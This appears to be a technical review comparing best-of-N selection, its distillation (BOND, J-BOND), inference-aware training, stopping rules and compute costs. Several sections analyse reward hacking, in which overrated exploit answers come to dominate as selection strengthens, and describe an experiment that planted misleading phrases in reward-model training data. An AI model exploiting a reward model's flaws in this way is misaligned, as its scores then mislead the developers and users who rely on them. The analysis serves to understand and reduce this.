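| Reward model | Rule | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | Best-of-N | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| | Pessimism | +0.9 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
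| ArmoRM, 7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |
| | Pessimism | +12.4 | +21.1 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weak reward model, where the reported errors are about one point. On the other two benchmarks they are four to six points, too large to tell the rules apart. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ but left best-of-N at a fixed, very large $N$. These tasks all have right-or-wrong answers, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N would do about as well on such tasks.

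### The reply based on win rates

Sriraman and Block measure success by the true win rate against the reference policy, and the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is how often $r$ and $R$ disagree about which of two random answers from the reference policy is better. They object to using average reward because reward models learn from comparisons, and multiplying all their scores by ten greatly changes the squared error without changing which answer best-of-N selects.

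They also use a more forgiving measure of coverage,

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \max\{0,\; \pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\},$$

the part of $\pi^*$ that remains out of reach when a method can make each answer at most $M$ times as likely. The win rate of best-of-N then falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most order

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

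If $N$ is well chosen, no method that only samples and scores can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The choice of $N$ matters because the first term still grows with $N$. In the opening example, the reward model misjudges only about 2% of pairs, yet the true win rate falls to 8% at $N=256$.

The two papers don't contradict each other, and Sriraman and Block say so themselves. They prove different things under different assumptions:

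| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | True win rate |
| Assumption about the reward model | Small squared error | Few misjudged pairs |
| Best-of-N with the best $N$ | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with $N$ too large | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have a very large squared error because its scale is wrong. It can also give every answer a score very close to the true reward and still misrank many pairs, if most answers are almost equally good. Misranking these near-ties lowers the win rate but hardly affects average quality.

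In practice, win rate and average quality differ most when rare answers have extreme consequences. If one medical answer in a thousand is dangerous instead of merely poor, the win rate barely changes, but average quality may fall a lot. Win rate therefore seems a reasonable goal for a chatbot explaining why the sky is blue, but a poor one where a single bad answer can do serious harm.

Sriraman and Block also propose their own protection against a large $N$, which is to draw $N$ answers, keep the top $1/M$ by score, and return one of those at random. As $N$ grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches the reference policy restricted to answers above a fixed score quantile, which is the same distribution that rewind-and-repeat produces. With $M = 16$, exploits would make up 16% of returned answers in the opening example, even with unlimited draws.

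The rule needs no estimate of $\lambda$ and no rejection sampling. In an entirely theoretical paper, the researchers prove that its win rate falls short by much less than the pessimistic rule's on some problems. But $M$ needs tuning just as $N$ does, so they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless developers particularly want protection against drawing too many answers.

### Changing the rule from prompt to prompt

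Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) argue that the right amount of caution depends on how a prompt's scores are distributed near the top. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the chance that an answer scores within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. Only 1% of answers score above 0.9 when $\kappa = 0.5$, which they call light-tailed, compared with about 32% when $\kappa = 2$, which they call heavy-tailed.

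Their analysis favours aggressive selection when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom return the few outstanding answers. It favours caution when many answers score near the maximum, because selecting harder for the highest score then offers less gain and more risk of choosing an overrated answer.

The method weights each answer by

$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\,\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

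where $\lambda$ is now a fixed setting that controls the strength of selection. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential $e^{r/\lambda}$. At $\alpha = 2$ it is a straight line, as in pessimism. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$.

For each prompt, the program estimates $\kappa$ from the highest $\sqrt N$ scores and sets $\alpha = 1 + \kappa/(\kappa+\kappa_0)$. The constant $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts, so a prompt with the median estimate gets $\alpha = 1.5$.

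In the plots for maths, multiple-choice questions and conversation, with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-N eventually lost true quality as its scores rose, and pessimism levelled off early, as expected. The adaptive rule reached higher peaks than pessimism and avoided best-of-N's later decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy below about 50 draws and that a distribution with several peaks can distort it.

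A deeper limitation is that $\kappa$ comes entirely from the reward model's scores. A single answer scored far above the rest gives the same estimate whether it is excellent or an exploit, and the rule may select aggressively in either case. The shape of the score distribution can suggest how much a prompt has to gain from selection, but checking whether the high scores are right requires information from outside the reward model.

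### Using real feedback to choose N

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses that outside information. Suppose a company has shown users one ordinary answer per prompt and recorded whether it helped. The method uses these records to estimate how well best-of-N would have done at many values of $N$, without testing each one on users.

Best-of-N makes an answer at quantile $u$ about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, so the program weights each recorded answer by that factor. When estimating best-of-4, for example, an answer at the 90th percentile counts 2.9 times as much. The program gets the quantile by scoring extra samples, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. To reduce noise, it first predicts the quality of the selected answers, then uses the weighted records to correct the prediction.

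It is safer to choose $N$ using a lower confidence bound on its improvement over a single answer than using the estimate itself, which can be high by luck. The bounds are adjusted for comparing many values of $N$ at once. The rule picks the $N$ with the highest bound, or $N=1$ if no bound is positive. With enough data and 95% confidence bounds, the chance of choosing an $N$ that does worse than a single answer is at most about 5%.

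In the hardest test, which used Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K with a weak reward model, any selection lowered accuracy, so $N = 1$ was best.

| How the developer chooses $N$ | Average change in accuracy (points) | Trials in which accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | 73% |
| Highest lower confidence bound | −0.19 | 14% |

The safe rule helped a great deal, but 14% is well above 5%. At $N=256$ only answers near the top of the ranking carry much weight, so the 3,973 recorded prompts had an effective sample size of only about 25. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 85% of the time. A simpler version that used the weighted records without the predictions lowered accuracy in 1% of trials, but it gave up more of the benefit where selection worked.

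The guarantee also concerns the average over prompts. An $N$ that helps on most questions can still cause reward hacking on a few.

### Whether distilling ranks prevents reward hacking

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND's reward resists hacking because it depends only on rank and mainly discourages bad answers.

Using ranks removes only errors in the reward's scale. The exploits in the opening example still rank highest, and BOND's target includes them at exactly the same rate as best-of-N.

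The second property offers less protection as $N$ grows. The logarithm is nearly flat at the top, but the KL penalty has weight $1/(N-1)$, so a larger $N$ magnifies small differences in reward. For $N=4$, the target multiplies the probability of a top answer by a factor only 1.4 times the factor for an answer at the 90th percentile. This ratio is 4.9 for $N=16$ and about 500 billion for $N=256$.

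Repeated distillation reaches those values of $N$ gradually. In the opening example, perfectly distilled rounds of best-of-2 would raise the share of exploits from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 27%, 47%, 72% and 92%. The early rounds would look harmless in a small test, and the average reward would rise throughout.

The main BOND experiments don't test the conjecture. They track reward-model scores, quantiles and KL divergence, all of which could improve while true quality fell. Amini and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries comes closer to a test because it used a separate judge, but its comparison with PPO was uneven, so it can't isolate the benefit of ranks. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could introduce a known flaw into a reward model, train one model with ranks and another with raw scores to the same KL divergence, and count how often each exploits the flaw.

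Real distillation is also imperfect, and it is unclear whether this slows or speeds the spread of exploits. A model that recovers only half of the gain from selection might also learn only some of the exploits. But a stock phrase that inflates the reward is probably easier to learn than the qualities that make an explanation good. Exploits could then spread faster than the formula predicts, including to prompts where they were originally rare.

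One possible remedy is to distil a safer procedure than best-of-N, such as the pessimistic rule or the top-quantile rule. Developers could do this because fine-tuning requires only samples from the target procedure. Hsu and colleagues suggest distilling their adaptive rule as future work. In the opening example, a perfect copy of the pessimistic rule with $\beta = 0.2$ would write exploits 3.8% of the time, however many answers the developers drew to create its training data.

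### What calibration protects against

In an appendix to *InfAlign*, Balashankar and colleagues test reward hacking by planting misleading phrases in the data used to train reward models. They began the preferred answers with "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data and "Sure" in the helpfulness data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse answer had the phrase, so a model that relied on it would choose wrongly. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones.

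*InfAlign* proves that exact calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores the answer that begins with "Sure" higher, its calibrated version can't score the other one higher. Converting scores to quantiles therefore can't by itself explain better accuracy on such pairs. More likely, separate training made the paper's calibrated reward models rely less on the phrase. The experiment also measures only the accuracy of reward models and doesn't test whether policies trained on them write fewer exploits.

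Calibration probably does help keep exploits from dominating training. It puts all prompts on the same scale, so an exploit can't dominate just because raw scores vary widely on its prompt. With 100 stored answers per prompt, every answer that beats all 100 also gets the same calibrated reward, so an extremely rare exploit gets no more than any other answer that beats them all.

The exponential transformation that follows calibration may undo some of this protection. It rewards the top few percent of answers, where a reward model's mistakes are likely to be overrepresented because an answer can rank that high by being overrated. No experiment in *InfAlign* separates the two effects, but its toy formulas allow a calculation. The table shows hypothetical cases in which 1% of the reference policy's answers are bad and a flaw ranks them either above all others or around the 80th percentile. Both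 trained policies are 0.64 nats from the reference policy, the same distance as best-of-4.

| Policy | Answers drawn | Bad answers returned, if ranked at the top | Bad answers returned, if ranked near the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Perfectly distilled from best-of-4 | 1 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Perfectly distilled from best-of-4 | 4 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Trained with $e^{10u}$ | 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
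| Trained with $e^{10u}$ | 4 | 41% | 0.2% |

The calculation suggests that training with the exponential makes reward hacking far worse when the reward model gives its very highest scores to wrong answers, because training and selection then both favour those answers. The same training almost eliminates answers that the reward model overrates only moderately. Whether a transformation for best-of-N increases reward hacking therefore depends on where the reward model's errors lie.

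Training on the true reward of the selected answer, as Chow and colleagues do, reverses the incentive. If 1% of answers are exploits, best-of-64 returns one 47% of the time. Reducing the share of exploits to 0.9% lowers this to 44%, so removing exploits raises the reward much more than it would if training scored single answers.

This protection requires the true reward during training, which is expensive to obtain for conversation. It is also specific to one verifier, so a replacement verifier may have weaknesses that training never addressed.

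### Repairing a flaw after deployment

If a reward model only selects answers, developers can replace it without changing the policy. The GSM8K experiments in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* show how much the choice of reward model can matter. The experiments used two of similar size, the older OASST model with 1.4 billion parameters and a newer Skywork model with 1.7 billion. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

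| Reference policy | Selection by OASST | Selection by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

A better reward model turned a loss into a gain for two of the three policies. Developers can also reduce $N$ until a better one is ready. In the opening example, going from 256 draws to four would cut the share of exploits from 92% to 3.9%.

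The flaw can't be switched off in the same way in a distilled policy, because it is now in the weights. Developers can return to a checkpoint from an earlier round, which loses everything the later rounds taught, or retrain with a corrected reward model. They could also add a selection step with the corrected reward model, but a badly affected policy may produce few acceptable responses to select from. If it writes exploits 92% of the time, all 16 draws will be exploits for about 28% of prompts. The original reference policy, which writes exploits 1% of the time, would practically never have this problem.

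A policy with inference-aware training falls between these cases. Its owners can replace the reward model used for selection, but training with the old one still affects which candidates the policy generates. In the calculation above, the policy trained with $e^{10u}$ writes exploits 12% of the time, so four draws almost always include an answer that isn't an exploit, and a corrected reward model could reject most of the exploits straight away. However, the policy was trained to produce answers the old reward model ranked highest, and the new one may prefer others. None of the papers measures how much of the benefit of inference-aware training remains after such a replacement.

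## Compute costs, and which approach suits which deployment

Distillation and inference-aware training both add computation before release, but they differ in how much computation each request needs afterwards. Counting generated answers is a convenient way to compare them because, as Sessa and colleagues note, sampling text is the main bottleneck in this kind of training.

### Answers generated and scored

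The table uses the settings from the main experiments. Pass@k training can use fewer samples, such as the 16 per problem in Walder and Karkhanis's runs.

| Approach | Reference answers stored per prompt | New answers per prompt at each update | Scores per prompt at each update | Answers per request in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | 0 | no training | no training | $N$ |
| J-BOND | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
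| InfAlign (CTRL) | 100, each scored once | 1 | 1 | $N$ |
| Training through a verifier (BoN-RL-V) | 0 | 32 | 32 from the verifier, 1 from the answer key | $N$ |
| Pass@k training (BoN-RL-S) | 0 | 32 | 32 from the answer key | $k$ |

Each candidate answer also needs a score, so best-of-16 requires 16 calls to the reward model per request. Checking a maths answer against a key takes almost no compute, while a large reward model can use as much per call as the policy.

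Chow and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps with 32 problems per batch and 32 answers per problem, which makes 2.56 million answers. Balashankar and colleagues needed about 180 answers per prompt: 100 stored ones and one for each of 80 epochs. If they trained on all 44,000 prompts in the helpfulness data, the total was about 7.9 million. J-BOND used batches of 128 prompts, so at three answers per prompt, a run of 10,000 steps (an assumed length) would generate 3.84 million. The three methods therefore need similar amounts of training compute, at least if their answers are of similar length. The last column of the table shows a larger difference.

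Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration takes 29% of training time, but this may be too low because it counts only arithmetic operations. Generating an answer token by token takes longer than processing a finished one, and the stored answers used for calibration make up 100 of the method's 180 generated answers. If generation takes up most of the running time, calibration's share could approach 56%.

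### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose a developer replaces best-of-16 with a distilled model that answers once. Each request then saves 15 answers, and the assumed J-BOND run recovers its generation cost after

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 128 \times 3}{16 - 1} = 256{,}000 \text{ requests}.$$

This leaves out the compute needed to update the model and score answers. For a rough upper estimate, suppose that generating an answer takes no more compute than one forward pass over it, and that the reward model is as large as the policy. Each prompt then takes 13 passes: three for generation, three for scoring, one to get the anchor's probabilities, and six for updates on two answers. A best-of-16 request takes 32 passes including scoring, so the distilled model saves 31. The break-even point rises to about 537,000 requests. In practice generation is slower than a forward pass, so the true figure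 probably lies between this estimate and the previous one.

A service with a million requests a day would recover the compute used for distillation within 6 to 13 hours. An internal tool with 1,000 requests a day would need 8 to 18 months. If its owners replaced the model every three months, each version would handle only about 90,000 requests, too few to recover that compute.

Other changes to the example move the simpler figure of 256,000 considerably:

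| Change | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| The distilled model replaces best-of-64 | 61,000 |
| The distilled model replaces best-of-4 | 1,280,000 |
| The developer revises the reward model three times and retrains fully each time | 1,024,000 |
| A better stopping rule already saves 35% of the answers in best-of-16 | 409,000 |

The third change matters most for young products, whose developers are still finding flaws in the reward model.

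The example also assumes that the distilled model is as good as best-of-16, although distillation in *RAFT* fell well short of its target. If the distilled model is only as good as best-of-4, it saves three answers per request at equal quality, and the break-even point is again 1.28 million.

This calculation doesn't apply to a developer who would have used reinforcement learning and served single answers anyway. The REINFORCE runs that Sessa and colleagues used for comparison drew two answers per prompt. J-BOND draws three, so it generates 50% more answers during training but needs no extra compute in deployment. The developer then only has to decide whether J-BOND produces a better model.

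Inference-aware training reduces the cost of a request only if the developer accepts a smaller $N$. After Chow and colleagues trained a 2B model through the verifier, it scored 26% with one answer, almost matching the 26.8% that the original model reached with best-of-32. A developer satisfied with that accuracy could drop selection, save 31 answers per request and recover the generation cost after about 83,000 requests. With an exact test, the trained model's 32 attempts matched about 70 by the original, according to the fitted scaling curve. That saves 38 answers per request, so the developer would break even after about 67,000 requests. A developer who keeps $N$ at 32 instead gets higher accuracy at the same cost per request.

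### Stopping early

These calculations treat best-of-N as a fixed bill of $N$ complete answers, but often a program can stop sooner. With an exact test it can simply stop at the first correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

With a limit of 16, the average is about two attempts when $p = 0.5$ and eight when $p = 0.1$. Single-answer accuracy therefore has some value even when the user will get many attempts. Training for pass@k puts little weight on easy problems, and if $p$ on such a problem is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average rises from 1.1 attempts to 1.7.

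When the score comes from a reward model, no answer is certainly good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the decision as a classic problem in economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep the best one. The optimal rule is to stop once the best prize so far reaches a threshold $\tau$, at which the expected gain from one more box equals its cost $c$:

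$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, v-\tau)\big] = c .$$

For example, let the prize $v$ be an answer's quantile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected gain is then $(1-\tau)^2/2$. If another answer is worth generating only when the expected gain is at least 0.005, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.9 and the program generates ten answers on average.

In practice the distribution of rewards is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it while sampling and set the stopping threshold at a cautious upper estimate, so that sampling doesn't end too soon. On two sets of conversational prompts, the method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers. For best-of-16, that saving would raise the break-even point for distillation from 256,000 requests to between 305,000 and 409,000.

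However, the program draws answers one after another, so a difficult prompt can take a long time. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, compromise by drawing small batches and stopping after the first batch that contains an acceptable answer. Ordinary preference data can't show what is acceptable, because it records only which answer is better. Rho and Lee therefore let labelers reject every answer, and set the reward of rejection to zero. A positive score then means an answer is acceptable.

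Two settings were tested on a film-review sentiment task. One stopped at the first acceptable answer and was 22% faster than best-of-N on average. The other returned nothing unless an answer was clearly acceptable, and it let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers. Neither training approach offers the option of declining to answer or passing the request to a person, and a distilled model has no selection step that could provide it.

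### Dropping weak candidates before they finish

With long reasoning, each candidate solution takes more computation, but there is also time to abandon bad candidates before they finish. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) start 64 solutions, pause them after 2,048 tokens, and finish only the eight most promising. A small trained module scores each partial solution from internal results the model has already stored, so scoring takes little extra computation.

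The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy is the average over the solutions that the program finishes. The last column is the total divided by the average length of a full solution.

| Test | Accuracy, all 64 | Accuracy, chosen 8 | Tokens, all 64 | Tokens with pruning | Equivalent number of full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 71.0% | 75.4% | 673,000 | 191,000 | 18 |
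| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 65.6% | 77.5% | 277,000 | 143,000 | 33 |

The saving is smaller on the science questions because their solutions are shorter. Writing 64 openings of 2,048 tokens each takes 131,000 tokens, which is most of the total on both tests. For a chatbot whose complete answers are a few hundred tokens long, this check would come too late to save anything.

Training the module also takes compute. To label each opening, Bi and colleagues generated several continuations, for example 32, and counted how many succeeded. They describe the trained module as reusable across tasks, but a new policy would probably need a new module because the module depends on the old policy's internal results.

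An ordinary reward model is less good at judging openings because it is trained on complete answers. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found little correlation between such a model's scores for partial answers and its scores for the finished ones. It instead scored partial answers with a model trained by DPO, which gives a usable signal for each token, and branched repeatedly from the best openings. This method won 55% of comparisons with best-of-N while using 6.3% of the computation. Savings that large require a large $N$, since 6.3% of the computation for best-of-16 is only enough to generate one answer.

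Majority voting can also be stopped early, because the leading answer often settles long before every solution is complete. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) extracts the current answer from every unfinished solution at intervals, drops solutions that deviate from the consensus, and stops when the consensus is stable. It needs no training and reduced total token use by more than 25.8% compared with standard voting, with competitive accuracy.

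All of this weakens the economic case for distillation and strengthens the case for inference-aware training, whose main expense is the selection step. But pruning also changes the procedure, because a policy trained for best-of-32 learned from complete candidates, and a check at 2,048 tokens may discard an unusual solution that starts slowly. Encouragingly, Balashankar and colleagues' policies kept their advantage under a rule that stops at a threshold, but that rule still scored complete answers. Including the pruning step in training would remove the mismatch and reduce the compute needed for each training step.

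### Waiting time

Drawing 64 answers at once need not take 64 times as long as drawing one, but on limited hardware it is far from free. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, measured the time per problem on AIME 2025 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model running on a single GPU:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 77.5% | 26,000 | 204 |
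| Majority vote over 64 | 83.3% | 1,691,000 | 2,259 |
| DeepConf, which stops solutions with low confidence | 81.7% | 916,000 | 1,475 |
| STEP, Liang and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 990,000 | 891 |

STEP generated more tokens than DeepConf but finished much sooner because its solutions never wait for GPU memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token it generates, and the results for 64 long solutions fill the GPU's memory. The software then suspends some solutions until others finish, and later has to recompute the results it discarded. On a smaller model, this waiting took about 40% of the total time. STEP instead uses a small network to score each solution at every reasoning step, and deletes the lowest-scoring one whenever memory runs out.

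Even so, STEP took more than four times as long as generating a single solution. More GPUs would shorten the wait but cost more. Selection also stops a chatbot from showing its answer as the model writes it, because the winning candidate isn't known until the candidates are complete or nearly so. That alone may rule out selection for voice assistants and code completion.

### What developers say they use

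Developers have disclosed more about distillation than about inference-aware training. According to Sessa and colleagues, Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B) and CodeGemma 1.1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies. Gemma 3 also learned from a larger teacher model, and its rewards included human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers to maths problems. The description of the training techniques gives no details of the improvements to BOND, so nobody outside Google can tell how much BOND contributed.

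Distillation particularly suits models whose weights Google releases, because the people who download them usually run them on their own hardware, without Google's reward model. Any benefit from selection therefore has to be trained into the weights before release.

Meta used the simpler method of fine-tuning on selected answers. Qiu and colleagues report that Meta combined rejection sampling with PPO over several rounds for Llama 2 and used rejection sampling to generate training data for Llama 3.

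Several companies sell the opposite arrangement, in which the model explores multiple lines of reasoning for each request. When Google released Deep Think for Gemini 2.5 in August 2025, it said that the system generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them, and that new reinforcement learning techniques encourage the model to use these longer reasoning paths. This sounds like inference-aware training, but Google did not publish the objective. The same month, OpenAI said that GPT-5 Pro uses parallel computation at inference, but did not explain whether training prepared the model for it. It is therefore unclear whether any major product uses an objective like those of InfAlign or BoN-RL.

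### Choosing an approach

A developer who can't change the weights can use only selection and the methods that reduce its compute. Selection also makes sense when traffic is low or the reward model is still changing, since a newly trained model may not be used long enough to save as much compute as its training took.

For a developer with access to the weights and enough traffic, the choice next depends on whether users can wait. Distillation is the natural choice if they can't, or if other people will run the model without a verifier. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a strong alternative in these cases, because it also produces a model that answers once, and J-BOND's measured advantage over it on conversation was small.

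If users can wait, inference-aware training is worth considering, but only when the developer knows what the selection step will be. How to train then depends on what can check an answer:

| Available during training | Available in use | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | The same test | Pass@k |
| Answer key | Learned verifier | Training through that verifier |
| Answer key | No verifier | Majority voting |
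| Reward model | The same reward model | A transformed reward, as in InfAlign |

The first row has the strongest evidence and the least risk, because optimizing harder can't exploit a correct test. Formal proofs and code with thorough unit tests fit it well. In the last row, the gains were 3 to 8 points at best, and any flaw in the reward model affects both training and selection. A developer in that position might reasonably try a better reward model or a stopping rule first.

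The exact $N$ matters less than the kind of inference procedure. InfAlign's exponential rewards worked for $N$ from 2 to 32, but policies trained to give one correct answer among five would do badly under majority voting. If customers will use different procedures, a model trained for single answers is the safer default.

Developers can also use both approaches in sequence, training a policy for best-of-4, keeping it for difficult requests, and distilling its selected answers into a second model for requests that need a quick reply. Under InfAlign's toy formulas, perfectly distilling best-of-4 from the reference policy gives a model that beats that policy 80% of the time, and a second round raises this to 94%. Training with $e^{10u}$ to a divergence of 0.64 nats and then distilling best-of-4 once gives a win rate of about 97%. These are win rates according to the reward model, so the quality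 people see could improve by much less.

The reverse order, distilling first and then training for selection, starts from a better policy, but that policy's answers may have become too similar for selection to help much. Before starting the second stage, a developer can check for this with little compute by drawing 16 answers per prompt from the distilled model and measuring how much better the best one is than a typical one.
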